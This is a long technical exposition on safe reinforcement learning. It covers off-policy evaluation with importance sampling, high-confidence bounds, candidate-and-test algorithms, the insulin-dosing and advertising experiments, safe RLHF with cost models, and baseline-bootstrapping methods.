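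How conservative the t-test is depends on the direction of the skew. A sample that could push a lower bound too high usually contains a few very large values. These raise the average, but they also raise the estimated spread, which widens the margin. For an upper bound on rare harm, the same skew is dangerous, as in the earlier example of 50 days without hypoglycaemia.

The approximate methods need much less data. According to *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016), bootstrapping is about ten times as data-efficient as the exact inequalities. Thomas suggests that the bootstrap may be reliable enough even for high-risk uses, since medical researchers commonly rely on it. This argument is reasonable when the sample is large and the weights are moderate, but much weaker when two or three trajectories account for most of the total weight, because resampling cannot produce a large value that is missing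 from the log.

### A new advertising policy

Thomas tested the exact method on a problem of realistic size, using a simulator that software at Adobe Research had fitted to data from the website of a Fortune 20 company. At each visit, the policy took ten numbers describing the user as input and chose between two groups of advertisements. A trajectory was ten visits by one user, and the reward was 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Most trajectories contained no clicks.

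The log had 100,000 trajectories. The existing policy generated 90% of them, and a policy that chose between the two groups at random generated the other 10%. Including random choices is common in industry because it makes the data more informative. The existing policy had an observed click rate of 0.00432. From this log, the truncation method gave a 95% lower bound of 0.00447 on the new policy's click rate.

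Because this was a simulator, Thomas could then run the new policy for 2 million trajectories, which put its true click rate at 0.004957. The bound was therefore correct, and it was high enough to justify the switch. But it was cautious, establishing an improvement of about 3% when the actual improvement was about 15%. A company deciding whether the gain would cover the cost of changing systems might have wanted a tighter bound.

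*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* used a simulator of another company's site and needed far more data than the thesis. Its 95% bound exceeded the existing policy's performance only after 2 million trajectories. Hoeffding's inequality never gave a bound above −22 clicks per user in a plot that extends to 20 million trajectories. The paper's trajectories were twice as long as those in the thesis, and its method used plain importance weights, whereas the thesis used a refined version.

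### Smaller weights

A reward cannot depend on actions taken after it, so *per-decision importance sampling* refines the estimate by multiplying each reward only by the ratios up to that step. In the doubling example, the first reward gets a weight of 2 and only the last gets 1,024. The estimate remains unbiased, but late rewards still have very large weights. Once the returns have been rescaled, the estimate can also be negative. The truncation inequality requires non-negative values, so Thomas derived a normalised version that is never negative.

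*Weighted importance sampling* divides the sum of the weighted returns by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of trajectories. The estimate is then a weighted average of the observed returns, so it can't exceed the largest of them. This reduces the variance but introduces a bias towards the old policy's performance. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate is just that trajectory's return, which reflects the old policy's performance. As data accumulate, the estimate moves towards the new policy's performance.

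In Thomas's experiments, the bootstrap with a weighted estimator gave the tightest bounds, but its error rate was well above 5% when the new policy was worse than the old one and data were scarce. *Bootstrapping with Models* argues that the bias causing these errors is harmless if the user only needs to decide whether to replace the old policy, because the bound for a worse policy will still be below the old policy's performance. This argument does not apply when the user needs to know that the new policy exceeds some absolute standard.

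*Doubly robust* estimators use a model to predict the return and importance weights to correct the prediction. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method from single decisions to sequences. For one decision, the estimate is

V̂(s) + w · (r − R̂(s, a))

where R̂(s, a) is the model's predicted reward for the logged action and V̂(s) is its prediction for the new policy as a whole. Take the two pairs of settings again, and suppose the model predicts 0.68 for A and 0.88 for B, both 0.02 too low. V̂ is then 0.80. For a B day with a return of 0.90, plain importance sampling gives 3 × 0.90 = 2.70, while the doubly robust estimate is 0.80 + 3 × 0.02 = 0.86. For an A day with a return of 0.70, it is 0.81. Averaged over the log, these come to 0.82, the correct value, even though the model was wrong. The weight now multiplies only the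 model's error. In the Mountain Car experiments of Jiang and Li, even a constant guess in place of a fitted model beat importance sampling most of the time.

For a sequence, Jiang and Li apply the same correction at every step, working backwards from the last. This removes variance from the old policy's random choice of actions, but not variance from the environment. They also prove that if the whole history may be needed as the state, no unbiased estimator can have lower variance than theirs has with a perfect model. That variance still contains squared products of the weights.

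A policy's performance can also be bounded without importance weights. *Bootstrapping with Models* fits a model of the environment to the log and runs the new policy in the model. It repeats this on many resampled logs and takes a low percentile of the estimates as the bound. The method can work with very little data, and it is one of the few options when the old policy's action probabilities are unknown. But if the chosen class of models doesn't include the true dynamics, more data will not correct the error. In one experiment, the wrong type of regression made the bound converge to a value that was too low. The paper warns that the error could as easily have made the bound too high, and therefore unsafe. It recommends the exact inequalities with importance sampling when safety needs a strict guarantee and enough data are available.

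*Marginalised* weights avoid the long product. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) defines the weight of a state and action as how often the new policy would visit that pair, divided by how often the pair appears in the log. If the new calculator gives a correction dose at high glucose on 6% of occasions and the old one did so on 3%, every such reward gets a weight of 2, whether the trajectory lasts a day or a month. But the method has to estimate these frequencies, and rare pairs can still have large weights. It also assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next, which plain importance weights do not require.

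### Long horizons in 2025 and 2026

That condition on the state largely determines how well a policy can be evaluated over long horizons. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) notes that statistically efficient methods exist if the system is Markovian and the data record every state through which long-term effects pass. Otherwise, the variance of general-purpose methods, including doubly robust ones, generally grows exponentially with the horizon. An insulin calculator falls into the second case because a glucose reading does not show how much insulin from earlier doses is still active.

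*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reports that when the state space is large, better estimators cannot in general avoid the exponential dependence on the horizon without further assumptions. Results that hold only in the limit of infinite data can hide this dependence. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* gives an example in which the limiting result looks acceptable but the finite-sample guarantee contains a term exponential in the horizon.

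Much of the recent work on confidence intervals offers guarantees that hold only as the amount of data approaches infinity. In *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call high-confidence evaluation relatively underdeveloped. Their method estimates the transition probabilities from the log, generates new logs by running the old policy in a model built from them, and evaluates the new policy on each generated log. It can use fragments of trajectories as well as complete ones. In a small problem with 10 steps and 100 trajectories, its 95% intervals contained the true value 93% of the time. Their average width was 1.36, compared with 1.53 for a bootstrap that resamples whole trajectories.

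The results were worse in a grid world where the agent walks beside a cliff. The nominal 95% intervals of Wang and colleagues contained the true value only 72% of the time with 50 trajectories, 86% with 100, and 95% with 500. Each figure comes from 100 repetitions, so it could be off by several percentage points, but not by enough to explain the shortfall at 50 trajectories. Resampling whole trajectories gave 93% coverage with 50 trajectories, but its intervals were on average 944 wide, which makes them of little use in a problem where the penalty for falling off the cliff is 50.

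*PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) supplements the logged data with synthetic trajectories from a generative model. One method estimates the new policy's performance from the synthetic trajectories, then corrects for the model's bias with reweighted real ones. Its intervals are asymptotically valid. Another method gives intervals for patients who start in a particular state. These have a finite-sample coverage guarantee, but it falls below the nominal level by an amount that depends on how well the weights are estimated. The experiments included simulated sepsis treatment and real hospital records.

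Mandyam and colleagues sometimes cap the largest weights at a value proportional to √n, where n is the number of trajectories. A cap of exactly √n would be about 32 for 1,000 trajectories. They note that their theory does not cover the resulting bias. The cap resembles the 2015 truncation, but the bias from that truncation could only lower a lower bound, which left the bound valid. Bias from the cap can shift a two-sided interval far enough to miss the true value.

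Another response is to evaluate only policies close to the current one. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* is part of recent work on such "adjacent" policies. If the new policy never makes an action more than 1.1 times as likely as the current policy does, the largest possible weight after 10 steps is 2.6, and Hoeffding's margin with 1,000 trajectories is only about 0.10. After 50 steps the largest weight is 117, so long horizons allow only very small changes. A clinic could improve its calculator this way, but it could not evaluate a radically different one.

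### One policy, fixed in advance

Let L(D) be the lower bound computed from the log D. For a policy π that someone fixed before examining the data, the exact methods guarantee

Pr(L(D) ≤ J(π)) ≥ 1 − δ

and the approximate methods aim for the same thing. The policy may come from anywhere, including another learning algorithm or a doctor's guess, but it must not depend on the trajectories behind the bound. Jiang and Li state this requirement for both importance sampling and their own estimator. If the log helped to choose π, the weighted returns may no longer average out to J(π). Some newer bounds allow for the choice: *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a method from 2024 that smooths the weights logarithmically instead of truncating them, and whose bounds are valid for selecting a policy as well as evaluating one.

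The truncation bound does not account for choosing a policy with the same data used to compute the bound. The 0.00447 figure is a 95% lower bound for one advertising policy, and the 95% confidence level would not apply if Thomas had picked that policy using the same 100,000 trajectories.

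## How does an algorithm return only policies that pass a safety test?

Choosing a policy and testing it on the same data can invalidate the lower bound, so many safe algorithms divide the log. They use one part to find a promising policy, the *candidate*, and the other to test it. The algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) works this way.

### One candidate, one test

The user supplies a log of trajectories, a minimum performance ρ₋ and a failure probability δ. The algorithm then takes four steps:

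1. It puts a fifth of the trajectories in a search set and the rest in a test set.
2. It uses the search set to choose a single candidate policy.
3. It uses the test set to compute a lower bound on the candidate's expected return, with confidence 1 − δ.
4. It returns the candidate if the bound is at least ρ₋, and No Solution Found (NSF) otherwise.

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 logged days and wants a policy with an expected return of at least 0.74. The algorithm uses 200 of the days to find a candidate policy and the other 800 to test it, reweighting their returns as in off-policy evaluation. If the lower bound on the candidate's expected return is 0.76, the algorithm returns the candidate. If the bound is 0.73, it returns No Solution Found (NSF), although the candidate's true expected return may well be above 0.74.

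### Why the split gives the guarantee

Let D₁ be the search set, D₂ the test set, c the candidate, and L(c, D₂) the lower bound. The algorithm fails if it returns c when J(c) < ρ₋. Since it returns c only if L(c, D₂) ≥ ρ₋, a failure requires

L(c, D₂) ≥ ρ₋ > J(c)

So the algorithm can fail only when the lower bound is above the candidate's true performance. Now hold D₁ fixed, along with any random numbers the search used. This also fixes c. The trajectories are independent, so D₂ is still a fresh sample, and the guarantee for a policy fixed in advance applies:

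Pr(L(c, D₂) > J(c) | D₁) ≤ δ

This holds for every possible D₁, so it also holds on average over D₁. Returning NSF never counts as a failure, so the algorithm's total failure probability is at most δ.

This argument holds no matter how the search chose c. Thomas and colleagues point out that any algorithm that learns from a fixed log could supply the candidate. Even if the search were designed to propose harmful policies, one would pass the test on at most a fraction δ of data sets. Chittepu and colleagues use essentially the same proof for language models, with an upper bound on harm in place of a lower bound on performance.

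Failure rates in experiments are often well below δ, partly because the algorithm can fail only if its candidate is unsafe. If the search proposes an unsafe candidate on 30% of data sets and δ is 0.05, the proof bounds the failure probability at 0.3 × 0.05 = 1.5%. The actual probability will usually be lower still, because a candidate far below ρ₋ is much less likely to pass than one just below it.

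However, the search must not use the test set. If the clinic sees that a candidate failed, adjusts the search and tests the next candidate on the same 800 days, those days have influenced the choice of candidate and the proof no longer applies.

### Choosing a candidate that can pass

A search that maximizes only estimated return tends to choose policies very different from the old one. These policies have large importance weights, which loosen the lower bound, so they often fail the test. The 2015 search therefore predicts whether each candidate policy will pass, using the search set to estimate the lower bound for the number of trajectories in the test set. Among the policies predicted to pass, it chooses the one with the highest predicted return. If none are predicted to pass, it chooses the one with the highest predicted bound.

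The two-settings calculator from the previous section shows why the size of the test set matters. The old policy chooses A on 80% of days and B on 20%. Suppose every A day returns exactly 0.70 and every B day exactly 0.90. A policy that always chooses B then has weighted returns of 4.5 on B days and 0 on A days, with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 1.8. With 800 test days, the margin of a t-test at δ = 0.05 is about 0.10, so the predicted bound is about 0.80 and the policy should pass at ρ₋ = 0.74. If the log had only 200 days, leaving 160 for the test, the margin would be about 0.23 and the predicted bound about 0.67, so the same policy would probably fail.

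These predictions tend to be optimistic when the search set is small. A search over thousands of policies favours those that happened to look good on a few dozen trajectories, and their apparent advantage disappears on the test set. This overfitting leads to more NSFs but doesn't make the algorithm less safe.

Thomas and colleagues reduce overfitting by keeping the candidate close to the initial policy π₀. They search only over mixtures

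απ(a|s) + (1 − α)π₀(a|s)

where α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5 and the initial policy takes some action with probability 0.4, the mixture must take it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. The algorithm chooses α by cross-validation within the search set. It optimises a policy on all but one portion of that set, scores the policy on the remaining portion, and repeats this for each portion. In Mountain Car, this reduced the data needed for an improvement with the exact bound from 900 trajectories to 400. The test was the same in both cases, so the saving came entirely from proposing better candidates.

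### What the split costs

Splitting the data between the search and the test weakens both. If the test uses 800 of 1,000 trajectories instead of all of them, Hoeffding's margin at δ = 0.05 rises only from 0.039 to 0.043, assuming returns between 0 and 1 and no reweighting. The effect on the search is much larger, since it has only 200 trajectories for choosing among perhaps infinitely many policies. Reversing the proportions would help the search but double the test's margin to 0.087.

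The main alternative is to use the whole log both to choose and to test policies, computing simultaneous bounds by dividing δ among the candidates as described earlier. The algorithm can then return whichever passing policy looks best.

| Method, with 1,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05 | Trajectories behind each bound | Hoeffding margin |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate, a fifth of the log for the search | 800 | 0.043 |
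| 2 candidates, no split | 1,000 | 0.043 |
| 3 candidates, no split | 1,000 | 0.045 |
| 27 candidates, no split | 1,000 | 0.056 |

The split already gives a better margin with three candidates, but it lets the algorithm test only one policy, chosen using 200 trajectories. With 27 simultaneous bounds, the algorithm has 27 chances to find a policy that passes, and it can compare the policies using all the data. Simultaneous bounds therefore suit a user who can list a few plausible changes in advance, as a doctor might, while the split is better for searching the millions of possible settings of a neural network, which are too many to list.

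### Testing several candidates on the held-out data

An algorithm can also combine the methods: it produces several candidates from the search set and tests them all on the test set. Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018) do this in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* to collect more varied data. They noticed that a log from a single policy favours candidates similar to that policy, because their importance weights vary least. An algorithm that deploys one policy at a time may therefore keep confirming small variations on that policy.

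Cohen and colleagues' algorithm deploys every candidate policy that passes the safety test and divides the next batch of trajectories equally among them. It finds the first candidate using the full search set and the others using random resamples of that set, so that the candidates differ. They prove that dividing the trajectories this way gives the candidates' estimates the same average variance as picking one of the deployed policies at random. But the variances are more even in the worst case, so candidates unlike any one deployed policy have a fairer chance of passing.

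Because the algorithm now tests several candidates on the same test set, it applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For each of r candidates, it computes a p-value, here the smallest δ at which that candidate would pass on its own. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kδ/r, and passes the k candidates with the smallest p-values. This limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of unsafe policies among those that pass.

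A limit on that share is weaker than the Seldonian constraint. Suppose 10 of 20 candidates are clearly safe and the other 10 fall just below the safety threshold. The safe candidates have the ten smallest p-values, so the unsafe candidate with the next smallest passes if its p-value is at most 11 × 0.05/20 = 0.0275. If the tests are independent, at least one unsafe policy passes about 24% of the time. Testing each candidate at 0.05/20 would reduce that probability to about 2.5%.

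How much it matters if an unsafe policy passes depends on how the passing policies are used. Cohen and colleagues give each one an equal share of the next batch, so a false discovery rate of 5% means that, on average, at most 5% of the new trajectories come from policies that passed in error. That might be acceptable for a website showing advertisements, but a patient who is given one of the passing calculators and keeps it may have an unsafe one.

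The experiments compared diverse exploration with an algorithm that tests and deploys a single candidate per round. On a small grid, with 40 trajectories per round and 50 runs of each algorithm, diverse exploration reached an average normalised return of 0.73, against 0.65 for the other. It confirmed an optimal policy in every run, after an average of 16 rounds. The single-candidate algorithm took an average of 22 rounds and failed to confirm one in 5 runs. The gains in Mountain Car and a second control problem were smaller. Errors stayed well below 5% throughout. The algorithms differ in both the number of candidates tested and the variety of the data, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

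### The insulin experiment

The insulin calculator of Thomas and colleagues, the best-known demonstration of a Seldonian reinforcement learning algorithm, uses simultaneous bounds on 27 candidates instead of splitting its data.

The patient was "adult#003" in a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved as a substitute for animal trials of diabetes treatments. Each simulated day had three meals of random size at random times. A doctor was assumed to have specified a range for each setting of the dosing formula, 8.5 to 11 for the carbohydrate setting CR and 10 to 15 for the correction factor CF. Each morning, the old policy drew a pair of settings at random from the rectangle formed by these two ranges. Each candidate policy would instead draw from a rectangle with a quarter of the area.

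This design avoids the long products of importance weights because the policy makes only one random choice per day. With the version of importance sampling used here, evaluating a candidate means averaging the results from the days whose settings fell inside its rectangle, about a quarter of the log. Thomas and colleagues then reduced the variance further with predictions from a model of a similar patient. They could not rely on that model alone to choose the settings, because the settings that were best in the model caused frequent hypoglycaemia in adult#003.

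The safety score included only the part of the return that penalises readings below the target. A candidate passed if the lower bound on its score was at least the upper bound on the old policy's score. This required 28 bounds, one for each of the 27 candidates and one for the old policy, so each t-test used a significance level of 0.05/28. In a large sample, this puts each bound about 1.8 times as far from its estimate as a level of 0.05 would. The algorithm returned the passing candidate with the highest predicted return.

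The comparison algorithm used the same 27 candidates and estimates but had no safety test. It output the candidate with the highest predicted return. Because the return penalises low blood sugar, this rule still favoured candidates predicted to cause less hypoglycaemia.

Thomas and colleagues gave both algorithms logs covering 5 days to a year, then simulated 500 more days to estimate how well each returned policy performed. In the 200 trials already mentioned, the comparison algorithm always returned a policy, and it was the only one that made low blood sugar more prevalent, mostly when the logs were short. The Seldonian algorithm sometimes found an improvement with one month of data and always did with five to six months.

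With about 75 days of data, the comparison algorithm's violation rate had fallen to roughly 5%. The Seldonian algorithm began to return policies frequently at about the same point. So it had mostly returned no policy while the data were too weak to support one, and the guarantee delayed the patient's improvement only a little.

As a check, Thomas and colleagues changed the safety score to require that time with *high* blood sugar not increase. Each of the 27 candidates either broke this constraint or lowered the return, and the algorithm returned NSF in all 32 trials. When they tried the different safety scores on all ten adults in the simulator, again with 32 trials each, the failure rates stayed well below 5%.

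The data collection is less reassuring. The doctor's rectangle contained dangerous settings as well as nearly optimal ones, and a patient would have had to use settings drawn at random from it for months. The old policy was also fairly easy to beat because it included the bad settings. It would be much harder to improve on the settings of a patient who already used one good pair every day.

### Language models and a learned measure of harm

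A safety test is easier to run on a language model than on an insulin calculator, because the candidate model can answer the test prompts in a laboratory, where harmful answers reach no users. The test therefore needs no importance weights, and its data are prompts held out from training.

Chittepu and colleagues used this in June 2025 to modify *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. They trained the reward model on helpfulness labels and added a *cost model*, trained on separate harmfulness labels, that gives more harmful answers higher scores. The safety requirement is that the language model's average cost score be at most a threshold τ.

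During training, the average cost score plus a safety margin had to stay below τ. The margin was deliberately large, at four times the usual t-test margin for one training batch, plus twice the margin for the test set. It steered training towards models that should pass, as the predicted lower bound did in the 2015 search. A single t-test on the held-out prompts then checked the finished model.

The guarantee applies to the cost model's scores, which reflect people's judgements only through the labels used to train the cost model. If the cost model fails to detect some kind of harm, a language model can produce a lot of it and still pass the safety test. More test prompts would not help, because they would only make the estimate of the cost model's scores more precise.

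The threshold has a further problem. The cost model learns from a formula that depends on the difference between two scores:

Pr(answer 1 is more harmful than answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(C₁ − C₂)))

Adding 5 to every score would leave all these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine which score separates harmful answers from harmless ones. Safe RLHF adds training terms that raise the scores of harmful answers and lower those of harmless ones. Chittepu and colleagues built on Safe RLHF but left these terms out, so a statement such as "the average cost is at most zero" has no fixed meaning until someone checks the scores against human judgements of individual answers.

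The experiments used small models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. In one, Chittepu and colleagues trained on 72,000 examples, reserved 4,000 for the safety test, and tried five thresholds from 0 down to −12. The model trained with the new method met all five, while the one trained with Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. Each result came from a single run and was again scored by the cost model.

As a separate check, GPT-4 compared answers from the two methods on 100 new prompts. It judged the new method's answers less harmful on 46 prompts and more harmful on 29, with 25 ties. It also judged them more helpful on 55 and less helpful on 30. This is some evidence that the cost model measures harmfulness, though the difference in harmlessness is modest for 100 prompts and GPT-4 is also a learned judge. A safety test in which people rated a random sample of the candidate's answers would support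 a guarantee about harm as people see it. The same proof would apply, but the test would cost more.

### A lower bound as the training objective

Some methods build the lower bound into the search. *Hi-CoLA* (Kang, Koutsopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies this to buses that follow a fixed route but can detour to pick up passengers on request. A detour serves extra passengers but delays those waiting further along, so the controller has to decide when it is worthwhile.

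Hi-CoLA starts with a log from the current policy. It creates many slightly altered versions of that policy, discards any whose action probabilities differ too much from the original's, and uses the truncation method to compute a 90% lower bound for each of the others. It then trains a neural network to predict the bound from a policy's parameters. This makes the search much faster, because the algorithm can use the network to find small changes to the parameters that should raise the bound. It keeps making such changes until the policy gets too far from the original.

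Kang and colleagues tested Hi-CoLA in simulation on a route with five fixed stops and four optional ones. Hi-CoLA raised average hourly ridership over the worst 5% of outcomes from 57.1 passengers to 63.5. The best of three standard methods for learning from logged data reached 62.0, and Daedalus, which repeatedly applies the 2015 candidate-and-test algorithm, reached 57.5. Hi-CoLA's performance also improved steadily during training in a simulation of a real bus route through a medical district in Chicago.

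Kang and colleagues describe the output as a "deploy-or-not certificate" against a baseline, but their procedure doesn't support the stated confidence level. It computes 90% bounds for many policies from the same log without correcting for the number of policies. The final policy's bound is a neural network's prediction, and the search selects for high predictions, which favours policies whose bounds the network overestimates. They describe no test on held-out trajectories. The steady improvement shows that the policies were good in these simulations, but estimating how often the method returns a worse policy would require repeating it many times with new logs.

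The comparison with Daedalus is also uneven, because Daedalus has to pass a test before it changes anything. A fairer comparison would keep Hi-CoLA's search and add the test. The proof allows any search, so Hi-CoLA could choose a candidate using part of the log, and the operator could then compute one exact bound for that candidate using the rest. Some candidates would probably fail, but the ones Hi-CoLA returned would have the 2015 guarantee.

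### How much data does an improvement need?

A safety test only requires the new policy to be good enough, and finding such a policy can take far less data than finding the best one. *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems* (Bastani, Bastani and Chen, 2026) analyses this difference for one-step decisions. There are k types of people and two treatments, and the log contains n outcomes for each combination. An optimal policy gives each type the treatment that works better for it. An improving policy only has to do better than giving everyone the same treatment, whichever treatment that is. It can leave some types undecided and give them the standard treatment.

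To find an improvement, it is enough to identify one type that clearly does better with the first treatment and one that clearly does better with the second. To find the optimal policy, the algorithm has to be confident about every type. In both cases, the number of observations that Bastani and colleagues prove sufficient for each combination is

n = 8σ² ln(2k/δ) / τ²

where σ measures the noise in comparing one treated person with one untreated person. The problems differ in the meaning of τ. For the optimal policy, it is the smallest treatment effect among all the types. For an improvement, it only has to be an effect size that at least one type reaches in each direction.

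In an example with ten types and δ = 0.05, the new treatment helps one type by 0.5σ, harms another by the same amount, and has an effect of only 0.05σ on each of the other eight. The formula gives about 190 observations per combination for an improvement and about 19,000 for the optimal policy. The second figure is 100 times as large because the smallest effect is a tenth the size of the largest, and the requirement grows with the inverse square of the effect size.

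The ratio between the two depends on the treatment effects. If the effect is the same size for every type, but positive for some and negative for others, the formula gives the same n for both problems. If some type has no treatment effect at all, finding the optimal policy takes an infinite amount of data, because the algorithm can never rule out a tiny effect in either direction. A search for an improving policy can ignore that type. The saving is therefore largest when finding the optimal policy would use much of the data on choices that hardly matter.

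Bastani and colleagues also show that an algorithm can sometimes establish that an improvement exists before it can find one. With very many types and one observation per combination, the evidence about any one type is too weak to act on. But if the old treatment is best for everyone, only a limited number of types should appear to benefit from the new one by chance. If clearly more types appear to benefit, some of them really do, though it isn't yet possible to tell which. Bastani and colleagues construct a case in which one observation per combination is enough to detect this, while any algorithm that assigns treatments in order of the apparent strength of the evidence needs a number of observations per combination that grows with k.

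A clinic that receives NSF could use such a result, because NSF can mean either that the log is too short or that the old policy is already as good as any alternative. Evidence that a better policy exists would be a reason to keep collecting data.

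## Can an algorithm avoid making things worse without testing the finished policy?

A safety test needs data that the algorithm did not use to find the policy, and a clinic with a short log may be reluctant to set any aside. Some algorithms instead get their guarantee from how they build the policy. They allow only changes to the old policy whose effects are small or well measured, so the new policy cannot be much worse.

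### Small steps away from the old policy

The *advantage* of an action, A_π(s, a), is how much the expected return changes if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the old policy π, instead of following π throughout. An obvious way to improve a policy is to switch, in every state, to the action with the largest estimated advantage. If the estimates are exact, this never lowers the expected return, but errors in some states can make the new policy much worse than the old one.

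Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this problem and proposed *conservative policy iteration*. They multiply returns by 1 − γ, so that a policy's performance J lies between 0 and the largest possible reward. For any two policies, the difference in performance is then

J(new) − J(old) = E[A_old(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

where the average is over the states and actions that the *new* policy visits. The log contains the states that the old policy visited. If a new insulin calculator recommends larger doses, the patient will have low blood sugar more often, and an average over the old log gives those situations too little weight.

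Kakade and Langford therefore move only part of the way from the old policy π to a promising policy π′, using the mixture π_new = (1 − α)π + απ′. The 2015 candidate search later used the same kind of mixture. When α is small, the new policy visits nearly the same states as the old one. *Safe Policy Iteration*, a later extension, relies on the same idea that one policy's action values are a good guide to another's performance when the two visit similar states.

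Let 𝔸 be the average advantage of π′ over the states that the old policy visits, and let m be the largest average advantage or disadvantage of π′ in any single state. Kakade and Langford prove that

J(π_new) − J(π) ≥ [α / (1 − γ)] · [𝔸 − 2αγm / (1 − γ(1 − α))]

The second term in the right-hand bracket is the penalty for moving away from the old policy. At each step, the mixture takes its action from π′ with probability α. Until it first does so, its states are distributed exactly as they were under the old policy. The probability that it has done so before step t is 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ, and the proof allows for a loss of up to 2m in that case.

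Suppose γ = 0.9, 𝔸 = 0.02 and m = 0.1, with rewards between 0 and 1. Switching completely to π′ gives a lower bound of −1.6, which is useless because performance can't fall by more than 1. The bound is positive only if α is below about 0.012. It is highest near α = 0.006, where it guarantees an improvement of about 0.0006.

The full algorithm repeats this step. It obtains a new π′, estimates 𝔸 from fresh trajectories, and stops if the estimate is too small. The algorithm must be able to restart the environment in states drawn from a distribution the designer chooses. With probability at least 1 − δ, every update improves performance from those states, but performance from the states where real runs begin can get worse.

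It also needs a lot of data. With four actions, rewards between 0 and 1, a target accuracy of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Kakade and Langford's argument requires about 1.4 million trajectories per update, and the guaranteed improvement in performance from each update is only 0.00014. This helps explain why Thomas and colleagues found the method impractical in 2015, when even 1,400 trajectories on their small grid were too few for a single change of policy. They noted that Kakade and Langford never meant their analysis as a practical guarantee of safety.

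### Trust regions

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), by John Schulman and colleagues in 2015, extends this theory from mixtures to any policy that assigns probabilities to actions. Its penalty depends on the largest change in action probabilities in any state. The penalty that the theory recommends would make the steps very small, so the practical algorithm instead puts a fixed limit on the average change across states. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from 2017, simplifies this by removing the incentive to move an action's probability far from its old value.

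These changes made the methods fast enough to be useful, but the inequality no longer applies to the policies they produce. A limit on the average change allows a large change in a rarely visited state, and that state may be the dangerous one. The algorithms also estimate advantages from samples, usually with a neural network, and can get the sign wrong.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) describes another difficulty with learning from a fixed log. An algorithm that must stay close to the original policy is too conservative, but if it only has to stay close to the policy from its previous step, many small steps eventually lead to the policy that looks best in a model fitted to the log, as they would with no limit. The algorithm could notice a mistake if it collected new data at each step, but a fixed log provides no new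 data.

### One error bound for every policy

From a fixed log, an algorithm can estimate the transition probabilities and compute an error limit e(s, a) for each state and action, based on the number of times the pair appears in the log. The limits are wide enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true transition probabilities lie within them for all pairs at once. The *plausible models* are those whose transition probabilities lie within the limits for every pair.

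If the set of plausible models contains the true one, then any statement that holds in all of them is true of the real environment. This applies to every policy at once, including one the algorithm chose by studying the same log. The algorithm therefore needs no held-out data and can compare a million policies without increasing its failure probability. The guarantee is still on the procedure, since δ limits how often a log produces a set of plausible models that excludes the true one.

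The simplest way to use these limits is to penalize uncertain actions. *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2018) describes an algorithm that subtracts γR_max/(1 − γ) · e(s, a) from each reward, where R_max is the largest possible reward. A policy's performance with these reduced rewards is never higher than its true performance, so the algorithm can return the policy if its reduced performance exceeds the baseline's known performance. But the penalties are severe. With γ = 0.95 and an error limit of 0.1, the algorithm subtracts 1.9 times R_max.

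Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, make a less cautious comparison. The standard approach requires the new policy's performance in its worst plausible model to be at least the baseline's performance in its best one. These may be different models, though only one can be true. Petrik and colleagues compare both policies in the same model and look for the policy π that maximises

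min over plausible models M of [J(π, M) − J(baseline, M)]

The baseline itself scores zero, so the best policy scores at least zero and is no worse than the baseline whenever the true model is plausible. The example they use to show the value of randomising also shows how the two approaches differ:

| Policy | Return in model 1 | Return in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 |
| Action A | 3 | 1 |
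| Action B | 2 | 2 |
| A or B with equal probability | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Choosing between A and B at random beats the baseline by 0.5 in both models, while neither action alone guarantees an improvement. The standard approach compares a policy's worst return with the baseline's best, which is 2, so it would reject both the random policy, whose worst return is 1.5, and the baseline itself.

Finding the best policy under this criterion is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Even finding the worst model for one given policy is NP-hard, because each change to the model can affect both that policy and the baseline. The problem can be solved efficiently if the effects of the baseline's actions are known exactly. Petrik and colleagues' approximate algorithm assumes they are, because in their view the log usually contains plenty of data about those actions. Laroche,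 Trichelair and Tachet des Combes object in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) that a baseline may occasionally try every action, in which case the algorithm would treat the entire estimated model as exact.

### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche and colleagues proposed a simpler rule, *safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping* (SPIBB). "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline, not the statistical bootstrap. The user chooses a threshold N∧. If a state-action pair occurs fewer than N∧ times in the log, the new policy must give that action the same probability in that state as the baseline does. The algorithm distributes the remaining probability among the state's other actions to maximise the expected return in the model estimated from the log.

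Laroche and colleagues illustrate one step with four actions in a single state:

| Action | Estimated value | Seen at least N∧ times? | Baseline probability | SPIBB | Relaxed variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

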